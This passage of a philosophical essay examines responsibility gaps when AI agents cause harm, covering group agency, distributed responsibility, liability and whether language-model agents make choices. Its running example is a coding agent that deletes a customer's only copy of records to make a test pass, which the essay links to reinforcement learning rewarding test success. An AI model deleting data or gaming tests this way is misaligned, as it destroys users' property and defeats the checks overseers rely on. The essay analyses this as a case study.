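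Blame for a harm does not seem to be a fixed total that the guilty divide among themselves, so one can question whether any of it can be left over. According to Da Silva, Pettit writes of a deficit in the moral "accounting books", as though there were such a total. But if two people plan and commit a murder together, each of them is fully to blame, not half to blame. If their shares can add up to more than the whole, there is no reason to expect the shares in other cases to add up to any particular total.

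A small fault can also have a terrible result when only one person is involved. A driver who glances at the radio for a second and kills a cyclist has done something slightly wrong, and most people would not look for someone else to take the rest of the blame. If the ferry disaster were the same kind of case, with many slight faults instead of one, it would be sad and perhaps infuriating, but it would not involve a responsibility gap.

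This is a strong objection to describing a gap as a total amount of blame that is too low, but it is less effective against the comparison with the reckless manager. The driver made one small slip, whereas the release board disregarded three competent warnings about a program that could kill people, which would be a serious fault in anyone who did it alone. A defender of gaps can therefore say, without assuming a fixed quantity of blame, that the organisation behaved as only a seriously culpable person would, even though no person in it was seriously culpable.

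### Blame for organising badly

Someone also chose the board's rule, and that person may be to blame even if the three members are not. Suppose that each member answers each question correctly four times out of five, independently of the others, and that the tests and the monitoring are adequate but the data are not. The board would then release the program about 8% of the time under its rule, but about 4.5% of the time if the members voted directly on the release, each supporting it only if she thought all three were adequate.

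One advantage of the rule is that when the data, tests and monitoring are all adequate, it releases the program 72% of the time, compared with 52% for a direct vote. Whoever chose the rule accepted more bad releases in exchange for more good ones. That could be sensible for a program that edits photographs but reckless for one that calculates drug doses for hospitals.

Thompson thinks we should look for faults of this kind, but warns that the problem of many hands recurs when we do. Many people shape an organisation over the years, and some of them have left by the time anything goes wrong. The people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to correct it.

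His solution is to appoint overseers in advance, with a specific duty to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty and disaster follows, we will know whom to blame, however many others contributed. Unlike the mayor whom the town declares guilty of every flood, the overseers would be to blame for failing to do something they had agreed to do and could have done.

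The overseers would need to be independent of the people they watch and know the organisation well. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, since overseers get much of the information they need from friendly colleagues. His proposal also does nothing about past harms. If the company had no overseer when it released the program, appointing one afterwards would not make anyone culpable for the patient's death, unless somebody should have seen the need for an overseer sooner.

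### The company as the bearer of the rest

Pettit argues that the company itself can be to blame, as a group agent, which is an organised collective that forms its own judgments and goals and acts on them. The release board shows how a company's judgment can differ from those of its members. The company judged the program ready for release, even though none of the people who made that decision for it thought it was ready.

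List also compares a company to the human body. When someone throws a stone, her brain and muscles contribute, but the person throws it, not her muscles. Similarly, a company acts only through its members, but its actions are not necessarily theirs. List sees no reason why the members' own responsibility should always add up to the company's.

List warns that it would be wishful thinking to assume there is always a group to blame when individuals are not. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, where nobody did anything wrong and the crowd is too disorganised to be an agent. There is nothing to blame, and he doubts that we should even call this a gap. A company must be fit to be held responsible, which depends largely on whether it has procedures for judging right from wrong and acting on those judgments. List would require powerful organisations, like AI systems in high-stakes settings,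 to meet this standard before they are allowed to operate, so if the ferry company lacked such procedures, it should never have been allowed to run a ferry.

Thompson gives group agency less weight. He points out that the state can fine or condemn an organisation whether or not the organisation is a moral agent, and that its members bear the consequences either way. This is true of liability, but it doesn't settle whether the organisation is culpable, and so whether a fine expresses deserved blame.

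People who agree with Sparrow that a culprit must be able to suffer have a different reason to doubt that a company can be to blame, since List argues that companies almost certainly have no conscious experiences. By Sparrow's standard, the ferry company is no better a target for blame than a military robot. On Pettit's account, a company could be to blame, and so in principle could a machine.

In Sparrow's argument, the aircraft's choice helps to create the gap, whereas in Pettit's a company's choice helps to close it, because the company can take the blame only if it made a choice of its own.

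This remedy works best when everyone who contributed belongs to the same organisation. In the case of the deleted records, the developer and the firm that installed the agent are separate companies. Each may be a group agent and bear blame for its own conduct, but they have no procedure for forming a joint judgment. If each company's share of the blame is also too small, there is no larger company to bear the rest.

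## Distributed agency and responsibility without fault

The developer and the firm that lost the records do not form a group agent, but some philosophers think an act can belong to people and machines together even without a group agent. On this view, agency is distributed across everyone and everything that contributed to the act. Responsibility may be distributed too, even if nobody was at fault.

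### Agents without minds

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that some software is a moral agent even though it has no mental states. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* summarises their argument in four steps:

1. If software can act on its environment and be acted on by it, can change its own state, and can change the rules by which it does so, it will appear interactive, autonomous and adaptive.
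2. Anything with these three features, described at a suitable level of detail, is an agent.
3. A moral agent must be able to perform actions that cause moral good or evil.
4. Software agents can perform such actions.

Unlike List's definition of an intentional agent, this argument doesn't require goals or any representation of how things are. Matthias's elevator easily qualifies as an agent because it responds to passengers, moves between floors and revises its own rules about where to wait. It also causes a small evil when it strands someone on the 34th floor.

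*Moral zombies* argues instead that a moral agent must be able to govern itself and be answerable to others. The disagreement is partly about what "moral agent" means. If it means only a source of good or evil, calling the elevator one gives us a reason to monitor it, repair it or switch it off, without requiring anyone to resent it. The clause about levels of detail also suggests that Floridi and Sanders were not thinking of blame. An engineer who looks closely enough at the elevator will find a learning rule that never changes, so at that level the elevator isn't adaptive. Engineers can reasonably choose whichever description helps them fix the machine, but whether someone deserves blame should not depend on how closely we look.

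### Making every node responsible

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) extends this approach to harms that people, programs and teams produce together through actions that are each morally neutral. Floridi traces the idea to the 2004 paper, which used the term "distributed morality" for good and bad results that emerge from many local interactions, as if by an invisible hand.

Floridi begins with a case in which Alice means to cause one thing, Bob means to cause another, and the two things together cause a harm. It does not follow that either of them meant to cause the harm. If neither did, and people are responsible only for what they intend, then nobody is responsible for it. Floridi concludes that ethics should not always require intention, and that we can instead start by asking whether those affected are better or worse off. He compares this to studying a vending machine, which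 moves from one state to another as it receives inputs. If we know which states are bad, we can tell that a change was for the worse without knowing who supplied the inputs or why.

This moves rather quickly, because most philosophers already blame people for some harms they didn't intend. If Alice and Bob should have foreseen the harm, they were negligent. Floridi's proposal is needed only where they could not reasonably have foreseen it. It has five steps:

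1. Identify the harmful result.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct the result.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

Floridi models the third step on back propagation, a method of training neural networks that works backwards from an error in the output to the connections that produced it. The comparison is loose, since back propagation adjusts each connection according to its effect on the error, while Floridi's default treats all agents alike. But Floridi lets an agent escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved, and lets a network assign responsibility in proportion to how easily each member could have avoided the harm.

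Responsibility here does not require intention because the aim is to change what the network does next. If everyone knows in advance that they will all be responsible, they will be more careful and will monitor one another. A machine can belong to the network without having choices of its own, provided it regulates its own actions to some extent, interacts with others and can learn to behave differently.

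Two Dutch Supreme Court rulings illustrate the proposal. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side. In a 1948 case, a third joined them, and the court held each of the three fully responsible because any of them could easily have put things right. A 1931 case involved a river where up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth tied up alongside, the court held only the fourth responsible because the others would have found it much harder to move.

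Both rulings depend on how easily each party could have ended the offence, which is close to an ordinary test of fault. A cyclist who keeps riding after a third cyclist arrives breaks a rule he knows and could obey by dropping back. He is slightly at fault, so his case is weak evidence that people can be responsible without fault.

Floridi calls responsible agents "blameable", but later says that the purpose of his proposal is to prevent evil, not to blame or punish anyone. The later description fits the proposal better. He admits that it will sometimes be unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not have prevented, and calls such cases tragic. He also worries that the proposal could make people too cautious and discourage innovation. Both points make sense for a system of incentives, but a person isn't culpable if it is unfair to blame her.

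In the case of the deleted records, the default makes the developer, the managers, the engineer, whoever carried out the migration and the agent each fully responsible. The firm might then start keeping backups, and the developer might retrain the agent. Responsibility can hardly mean more for the agent than a change to its training, instructions or permissions. These changes would protect future customers, but the customer in this case still wouldn't know whether anybody deserves blame.

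### Supervised partners

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the machine's agency a larger role. Like List, he thinks that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. A responsibility gap would also require the machine to be an autonomous agent in some significant sense, and he doubts that current machines are.

Nyholm distinguishes kinds of agency by what an agent can do. A robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal in light of its surroundings. A footballer who tries to score without breaking the rules has principled agency. Supervised agency adds an authority, such as a referee, who can step in. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its conduct and either defend that conduct or change it.

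Nyholm thinks automated cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated agency but never act independently of people. Humans start, supervise and manage them, so he describes what they do as a collaboration in which the humans are in charge. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* similarly proposes that we judge responsibility by looking at the joint task rather than at each party separately.

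Two crashes in 2016 show how the humans in charge can disagree about who was supervising. After one of its self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility. After a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars. A driver can take the wheel of one car, but only the company can change how all of them drive, so it is hard to see why supervising should be the driver's job alone.

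On Nyholm's account, the machine picks options in light of its goals, but people set those goals and can overrule it. This account can explain blame when a supervisor is negligent, but if the supervisor was careful, there may be nobody to blame. The engineer in the coding case supervised the agent in the sense that she could have stopped it, but she wasn't watching. Calling their work a "collaboration" doesn't settle whether she should have been. That depends on her job and what she knew.

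"Collaboration" may also be the wrong word. Two people carrying a piano upstairs share an aim, and each adjusts to what the other is trying to do. If a car cannot share an aim with its driver, she is using it, and we already hold people responsible for how they use their equipment. A practical difficulty, which *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* notes in reply to Nyholm, is that the networks that develop automated cars often have no clear hierarchy. When the people involved belong to different organisations, it is hard to say in advance who is in command.

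### Groups with human and AI members

A company might treat AI agents as members, like its engineers and managers. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox asks whether such a group could still be culpable. His example of a culpable group is the British state, whose health service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. The state knew the risk and later covered up what it had done. Many individuals may each have been only slightly to blame, but the state could grasp that what it was doing was wrong because its members could.

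A group that adds AI agents keeps its moral grasp as long as it has human members. But Storrs-Fox argues that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral grasp to that action, and that this requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. If AI agents handle everything from start to finish, the group may be no more culpable for the action than a dog is for dirtying a carpet.

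Storrs-Fox doubts that we can always blame the humans in the group collectively. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, are not a group agent, because they have no goals and do nothing together except as part of the company. They would still not be a group agent if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees.

This account does explain blame, and bases it on the group's capacities rather than the machine's. The AI member must act on goals but need not understand right and wrong. Storrs-Fox therefore thinks that mixed groups could fill some responsibility gaps, and that we often have reason to let AI agents act only as members of such groups.

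Suppose we count the coding agent as a member of the software firm. It deleted the records only a few minutes after opening the file, and no person took part in the decision. By Storrs-Fox's test, the firm is probably not culpable for the deletion itself, though it would be if an engineer had seen and approved the request to delete. Awkwardly, this means a firm can avoid blame for particular acts by taking people out of its decisions. We could instead blame the firm for organising itself that way, but this is culpability tracing again, and it works only if the firm should have known better.

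### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that once machines are autonomous enough, nobody can properly divide responsibility among individuals. They describe groups of people and machines that influence one another, and they require any division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** an agent has a share of the responsibility for an outcome only if its action affected the outcome's probability.
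- **Foreseeability bound:** an agent's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what the agent did and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity:** for every outcome, at least one agent's share exceeds some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares for each outcome add up to 1.

Machines can have shares too, and none of the axioms requires them to be autonomous. Autonomy enters through a separate assumption that each machine follows a mixture of two policies, one aligned with its human supervisor and one of its own that uses private information. Tibebu and Shemtaga then measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how often the machine acts outside the range its supervisor would approve, and how much of what it believes cannot be inferred from its supervisor's beliefs. They multiply the two figures to get the machine's "compound autonomy".

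The theorem applies to loops in which people and machines respond to one another. For example, a doctor might act on a program's recommendations and send her findings back to the program. Let n be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any machine in a loop of this kind. The proof runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend entirely on how the members of the loop respond to one another. By attributability, nobody outside the loop has a share in these.
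2. To foresee such an outcome, a member has to predict what the autonomous machines will do. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no member can foresee it with a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − Λ, so the n shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ).
4. By completeness, the shares add up to 1. This is possible only if Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n.

The limit, 1 − 1/n, is the accountability horizon, which is about 0.67 for a loop of three members. If Λ is 0.72, each member can have a share of at most 0.28. The shares then add up to at most 0.84, so at least 16% of the responsibility cannot be assigned to any member. Audits and explanations can help only by making the machine less autonomous.

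Compound autonomy measures the loss of control that Matthias described, and a machine can have a lot of it without making choices of its own. Tibebu and Shemtaga also define "evaluative autonomy", how far the machine's objectives differ from its supervisor's. Evaluative autonomy comes closer to having goals of its own, but the theorem does not use it.

They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which shows that their calculations are consistent but not that any real system is beyond the horizon. Their invented trading firm, with ten people and eight trading agents, scores 0.62, just below its horizon of 0.67. Even in a loop of two, where the horizon is lowest, a machine would have to act outside the approved range more than half the time for the system to cross it, and few firms would keep such a machine.

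A more basic problem is that the foreseeability bound and completeness can conflict even when no machine is involved. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so by the foreseeability bound his share of responsibility is at most a sixth. Nobody else can take the rest, but the man is a murderer and no blame is missing. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that responsibility can always be fully divided below the horizon, but their argument also requires the members' probabilities to add up to at least 1, and in the revolver case the total is only one sixth.

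The two axioms seem to belong to different kinds of responsibility. Whether someone is culpable depends partly on what she could foresee, but blame isn't a fixed total, so it need not add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness partly with a principle from Roman law that there is someone to sue for every actionable harm. That principle is reasonable for compensation, since somebody has to bear a loss of $200,000, but compensation need not depend on foresight. If we treat blame and compensation separately, much of the conflict between the axioms disappears.

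The coding case falls within the horizon because the agent deleted the records before anyone could respond to what it was doing. The agent had read that they were the only copy, so it could foresee the loss almost with certainty, and the axioms would allow it to bear nearly all the responsibility. But the axioms do not require the agent to be fit to be held responsible. They could be satisfied by assigning responsibility to something that nobody can fairly blame, which would leave the culpability gap unchanged.

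### Owing an answer

Several philosophers and lawyers have asked what people owe when a harm was nobody's fault. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people still owe an answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict moral answerability because it requires no fault.

Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver took every precaution, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he was being careful. Even if they already know this, Kiener thinks the driver owes it to them to say so. He builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, we still have that reason, and it is now a reason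 to do the next best thing. If we fail to take the children to the beach today, we should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver aimed to avoid hitting anyone and failed, so the next best thing includes giving the parents an answer.

An AI system can put many people in the driver's position. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither the engineer nor the owner need be culpable, but both have to answer for it. Someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the same crash a moment later does not have to answer for it, because the backup played no part.

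Kiener thinks AI produces too much responsibility. Hundreds of people may owe an answer, and the victims cannot question them all, but picking out a few would be arbitrary. One solution he suggests is for somebody to volunteer, which gives the victims permission to hold that person answerable.

In the coding case, the developer, the managers, the engineer and whoever carried out the migration all contributed to the loss, and each had some duty to guard against losing customers' data. The firm could reasonably answer on behalf of its own staff. The developer would have to explain separately why it sold an agent that it knew sometimes removes obstacles. None of these answers depends on whether the agent made a choice, and a customer could demand the same ones if a script had deleted the records.

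In 2022, Trystan Goetze used the idea of "moral entanglement" to argue that computing professionals ought not only to answer for the systems they design but to take responsibility for them, even when they are not to blame for the harm those systems do. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe this as a form of vicarious responsibility, meaning responsibility for what someone or something else has done. Parents take on something similar when they apologise to a neighbour whose window their small child has broken. The responsibility rests on the tie between designer and system, so the system need not choose anything, and an engineer could be entangled with a bridge in the same way. The idea is most convincing for someone who shaped the whole system, and less so for one of the hundreds who each worked on a small part of a language model.

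### Strict and vicarious liability

Under strict liability, someone has to pay for a harm even if they took all reasonable care. Under vicarious liability, one party pays for a wrong that another committed while working for it, as an employer does when its delivery driver carelessly injures someone. Courts can apply strict liability to AI without deciding whether the machine acted at all. Floridi notes that strict liability most often concerns defective products and harm done by animals.

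Vicarious liability requires more of the machine. In a footnote, List reports a referee's suggestion that if an AI agent acts in an "objectively unreasonable way" in pursuit of its owner's purposes, that could be enough to make the owner liable. The agent would not need to understand moral reasons, but it would need to have exercised some agency, since otherwise there would be no conduct to judge.

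Strict liability and vicarious liability can give different results. Of the five harms that remained each year after the developer's automatic check, the agent caused three by misreading damaged files and two by deleting records after reading that they were the only copies. Strict liability covers all five, but vicarious liability covers only the two deletions, because a careful person would probably have misread the files too. So the strongest legal reason to care about the agent's conduct comes from vicarious liability, which the law could replace with strict liability.

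In that example, the automatic check was worth its cost by Hand's test, and human review of the agent's work was not. If the developer pays only when it is negligent, it will install the check, skip the review and leave five customers to bear $1 million in losses. Under strict liability, where it pays for every harm, it will make the same two decisions but compensate the customers. It will also have to recover an extra dollar for each of its million tasks, so people may stop using the agent for tasks that aren't worth the extra dollar.

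When an AI system in a high-stakes setting is not itself fit to be held responsible, List would have its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it, backed by assets, guarantees or insurance to cover fines and compensation. He also mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a system's data so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions after an accident. List wants to stop people from escaping punishment by saying that "the algorithm did it". This arrangement can settle in advance who has to pay and answer for what a machine does. But agreeing to represent a machine doesn't make anyone guilty of what it does, as with the officer who agrees beforehand to take the blame for a weapon.

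Sometimes nobody is available to take on the liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper compares the agent to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay for damage when its owners are out of reach. Similarly, a court could seize the agent's money or stop its software without assuming that the agent has a mind, just as it doesn't assume that a ship has one.

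In the coding case, two companies could pay. If the developer had to cover the whole loss, the firm would have less reason to keep backups, so a court or a contract might need to divide the cost between them.

Criminal law is a harder case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) is about AI agents that hire people online to do physical tasks. An agent could go beyond its user's lawful instructions and arrange a crime, with each worker unaware of what the others were doing. Perhaps nobody would have the intention that a conviction normally requires. Krook proposes, among other reforms, strict liability for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge. This might deter people from ignoring those risks, but a criminal conviction also condemns the person convicted. Convicting a blameless person would treat her as culpable when she is not, so the gap in culpability would remain.

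### Whether payment and answers are enough

A critic can object that no-fault responsibility doesn't solve the original problem. The customer receives a cheque and an explanation, but still nobody is culpable for the loss of the records. Kiener replies that defenders of responsibility gaps have to show why anyone needs to be culpable. A gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. If people reliably answer for the harm their machines do, respect each other and take proper care in future, he finds it unclear what blame would add. If their answers reveal that someone was at fault, we can still blame that person.

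He is right about many harms. The lorry driver's case may be terrible for everyone involved, but once the driver has answered for what happened and the parents have whatever support they need, it would be wrong to keep looking for a culprit. The same goes for the three damaged files, which a careful person would also have misread. Money and an honest account would meet any complaint the customers have.

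But some harms call for more than payment and answers. If a contractor read that the records were the only copy and deleted them to save himself an hour's work, paying for them and explaining his reasons would not settle the matter, and the explanation would make it worse. The customer would want him to recognise that he had wronged her, and she could reasonably resent him until he did. Kiener chose the lorry driver because the driver did nothing wrong, so that case can't serve as a model for all harms.

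*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes going beyond payment by separating the ways we hold people responsible and distributing them among the parties. For example, a manufacturer might compensate the victims while the commander's career suffers, and others might face criminal charges or public disapproval. This works well for compensation, which can fairly fall on whoever can best afford it or prevent the next harm. It works much less well for disapproval, because people who don't deserve it have good reason to object, even if disapproving of them would be useful.

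Another danger is that developers could pay victims instead of answering to them. If a developer budgets $1 million a year for the last five harms, it may find it cheaper to pay each customer than to investigate. Nobody would then learn that an employee had noticed the agent deleting only copies and had kept quiet. There would seem to be a culpability gap only because nobody had looked for the culprit. Kiener's proposal avoids this as long as victims can insist on an answer as well as payment.

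Suppose that the developer and the firm investigate, find no one at fault, explain everything and pay the customer in full. No person owes the customer anything more, so the reply succeeds on this point. This matters in practice because a business that has lost its accounts probably needs money and a reliable explanation more than a culprit. Relatives of the prisoners killed by Sparrow's aircraft might see things differently. Even the customer might feel that something was missing, since the agent had opened a file that described the records as the only copy. If what the agent did resembles what the contractor did, the customer has a complaint that nobody can meet and the gap in culpability is real, but if the agent was only a complicated mechanism, the customer was unlucky and has been treated fairly.

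## Whether language-model agents make choices of their own

The customer's complaint about the lost records is impossible for anyone to answer only if the agent chose to delete them, much as a human contractor might have. List thinks some AI systems can make such choices, but Keshet thinks language models can't, however well they argue for what they do.

### Choice as part of the best explanation

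List's case is about free will, which he defines as three capacities that people ordinarily take one another to have. A person with free will is an intentional agent, sometimes has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over her actions, because her goals and beliefs make the difference to what she does. A judge looks for these capacities when distinguishing a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. A person can have them without breaking the laws of nature or having shaped her own character from scratch.

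List tests whether a machine has these capacities by asking whether we can explain its behaviour without them. We can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but a description of the switch explains everything it does. He thinks the same is true of a simple chess program, since a fixed rule determines its next move from each position. People are different, because nobody could explain from the firing of neurons alone why they vote as they do or turn up for work. On this view, an AI system would have free will if it were so complex that we could explain its behaviour only by treating it as an agent that chooses.

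Suppose we say the coding agent deleted the records because it wanted the test to pass and this was the quickest way. We are then comparing deletion with other things the agent might have done, such as rewriting the code or asking the engineer. If deletion had been the only thing it could do, its goal would not explain why it did that and not something else. So List argues that anyone who needs the explanation has to accept that the agent had alternative possibilities.

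A language model can be run so that it always takes the most probable token. It can then produce only one output for a given set of weights and an exact prompt, so it may seem that the agent never had an option besides deletion. List replies that what is possible depends on how finely we describe the system. The description "a coding agent that wants a test to pass and has found a file in an old format" fits many exact prompts. Some might lead to deletion and others to new code, so both are possible when we describe the agent by its goals.

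This reply can't establish choice by itself. The description "a roulette wheel that someone has spun hard" also fits many exact states, some of which end on red, but the wheel chooses nothing. A coarse description gives a system options to choose from only if the system is already an agent. But a critic who insists that this exact agent, given this exact prompt, could have done nothing else has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to a person whose brain obeys deterministic laws.

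The argument therefore depends mostly on whether goals are indispensable. A complete mechanical description of a language model exists, since the developer has the weights and a computer works through them for every token, but people can't follow it. If List meant only that people can't follow the description, a machine could lose its free will when researchers learned to read its weights, although nothing about the machine had changed. His better answer is that the mechanical description picks out the wrong cause. The coding agent could have deleted the records with any of several commands. Its goal explains both why it used the command it did and why it would have tried another if that one had failed, while the exact numbers behind the command explain only the first.

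That answer assumes that the agent has fairly stable goals and beliefs. List takes seriously the objection that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which gives inconsistent answers to different prompts and has no settled views. He replies, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict text might acquire something like beliefs as a by-product, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

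### An agent in Minecraft and an imaginary drone

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that agents built on language models already meet List's conditions. His examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. These agents combine a language model with memory and with components for planning and acting, so they can set goals, break them into steps and revise the steps based on what happens. In Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela says we have to assume that such agents have free will if we want to understand them and predict what they will do. He calls this "functional" free will and does not infer that they are conscious.

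Voyager, a Minecraft agent, is a more useful example than the fictional drone. Someone who knows that such an agent is looking for iron can predict that it will dig elsewhere if lava blocks its tunnel, even if it has never encountered lava before. The drone adds little because its author decides how it behaves. It can help us decide what we would say about a machine that behaved that way, but it can't show whether any machine does.

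Martela suggests that moral responsibility may move from developers to the agents themselves, though he grants that free will is not enough for this. List thinks that complex animals may have free will without being morally responsible for anything, because they lack moral cognition, the capacity to think about right and wrong. So an agent that meets his conditions for free will may be no more blameworthy than a dog. Few choices in Minecraft are moral ones, so we can't learn much from Voyager about how an agent handles moral choices.

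### Commitments that mean something to the agent

Keshet starts from responsibility and works back to the kind of agent it requires:

1. Only an agent that can hold commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To hold commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
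4. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot regard their actions as their own.
5. So language models cannot be morally responsible.

A person who deliberately deceives someone is committed to a course of action and can later defend or disown it, whereas a person who knocks someone over during an epileptic seizure isn't committed to anything. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs are more like the seizure in this respect, even when the model writes out its reasoning or compares several candidate answers. The model produces the most likely or highest-scoring answer without recognising anything as a reason for it.

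Keshet is right that drawing a token at random doesn't make an agent the author of its output. List can accept this because his account of choice doesn't depend on the random draw. If an agent's actions are choices because its goals guide them, they would still be choices if the agent always took the most probable token.

The fourth premise is the important one, and its two halves have different consequences for responsibility gaps. If an agent merely cannot regard its actions as its own, it may still be like a dog or a very young child, which can make choices but can't be to blame for them, and that leaves room for a gap. If nothing means anything to the agent, it is more like Keshet's thermometer, which has no view of the temperature it displays, and it makes no choices in any sense that could matter to responsibility gaps.

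### Training on a model's own outputs

Keshet supports the fourth premise partly by describing how language models learn. During training, a model learns to predict each token of human-written text from the tokens before it. Keshet writes that "sampling is not used during training", and infers that a model's competence comes from recognising patterns rather than grasping meaning.

This is an accurate description of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If the tokens are w₁, w₂ and so on, the developer adjusts the model's weights θ to increase

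Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

which is a measure of how well the model predicts what people wrote. The model does not have to produce any text of its own.

Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, where the model does produce its own text. For a task x, they adjust the weights to increase the expected score

Σ_y p_θ(y | x) R(x, y),

where y is a possible output and R(x, y) is its score. There are far too many possible outputs to add up, so the developer samples some from the model, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts to get some software through a test, and three succeed. Training makes those three kinds of attempt more likely in future. If one of them succeeded by deleting the file that caused the failure, and the scoring did not penalise this, training reinforces deletion too.

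This kind of training leaves a large record of what models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, some of them from reinforcement learning, for signs that Claude had reached the internet.

Keshet's description leaves out a stage of training in which models learn from the results of their own outputs. That stage makes it more plausible to explain a model's behavior by its goals. There is no obvious reason why a model that has learned only to continue text would have the goal of passing a test. But a model that developers have rewarded for passing tests may well behave as if it had that goal, including in situations that never came up in training.

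Reinforcement learning supports the claim that language-model agents choose in light of goals, but it is much weaker evidence that they can commit themselves to anything. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever also learns from the results of its actions, and nobody thinks it has committed itself to pressing the lever.

Keshet also argues, without relying on sampling, that words in a text-trained model are connected only to other words, so they cannot mean anything to the model without some contact with the world. Keshet thinks adding images and sound helps only a little, because such models still rely mostly on text. But a coding agent has a different kind of contact with the world. Its commands can delete a file or make a failing test pass, however anyone interprets the words. Such contact can't be enough for understanding, though, because a thermostat also has it and doesn't understand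 heating.

### Finding commitments in behaviour

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. A belief, for example, is any state, in a brain or a computer, that responds to evidence and combines with goals to produce action. Keshet replies that two systems can have the same inputs and outputs even if one system's states mean nothing to it. This is a better objection to judging minds by outward behaviour than to functionalism. A giant table listing a reply to every possible question might match a person's answers perfectly, but a functionalist could deny that it believes anything, because nothing inside it plays the role of a belief.

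Keshet can still insist that a state could play the whole role without meaning anything to the system. But then it is unclear what evidence could show whether the state means anything to the system, or why responsibility should depend on whether it does.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, accepts that responsibility requires commitments but proposes to identify them by what a system can do. Someone can be committed to a standard such as honesty and occasionally violate it, as long as she is prepared to criticise herself, accept criticism from others and try to do better. Fleig-Goldstein thinks researchers won't be able to identify such attitudes from a model's internal states any time soon. The proposed test is whether a system adapts its methods when its resources change, so that it keeps pursuing an aim as well as those resources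 allow. A system that can cope with more restrictions counts as more strongly committed.

One could try this on the coding agent. Suppose its aim includes protecting customers' records, and an engineer halves the amount of text it can keep in view. It might then forget a warning it read earlier, so an agent committed to protecting the records would start taking notes about which files have no copies, or stop and ask more often. If it becomes careless about records as soon as its resources are tight, but keeps finding clever ways to pass the test, it is committed at most to passing the test.

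A firm could learn something useful about its agent from this test. It is less clear that passing would make the agent open to blame, because a chess program could also adjust its strategy when it runs short of memory. Fleig-Goldstein leaves open whether responsibility also requires internal states like beliefs and desires, and claims only that the capacity would be enough to show that an agent has them. People who agree with Keshet will doubt that the capacity is enough to show this.

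### Pettit's conditions, one at a time

Under Pettit's conditions for fitness to be held responsible, an autonomous agent must face a value-relevant choice, be able to judge the options, and be able to act on its judgment. These conditions separate some of the questions that people confuse in this debate.

The coding agent plainly faced options that differed in value, but it is harder to say whether it faced them as an autonomous agent. List's argument supports the view that it did, and Keshet's counts against it. It is also unclear whether its designers' influence stops the choice from being its own.

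As for the condition about judgment, the agent had the evidence it needed, because it had opened a file describing the records as the only copy. Current models can also explain why destroying somebody's only copy of something is wrong. Keshet objects that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Models understand moral distinctions fairly well if understanding means being able to apply them to new cases, but their fluency is weak evidence of understanding if it means treating those distinctions as binding.

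*Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) applies List and Pettit's joint version of these conditions to language models and treats control as the main problem. A model can write that one action is better than another without being able to bring either about. That fairly describes a chatbot answering questions about imaginary dilemmas, but an agent with tools writes commands that take effect. The coding agent could have left the records alone by not writing a command. Another reason to doubt its control is that the judgment a model gives when asked might not guide its actions while it works.

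### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

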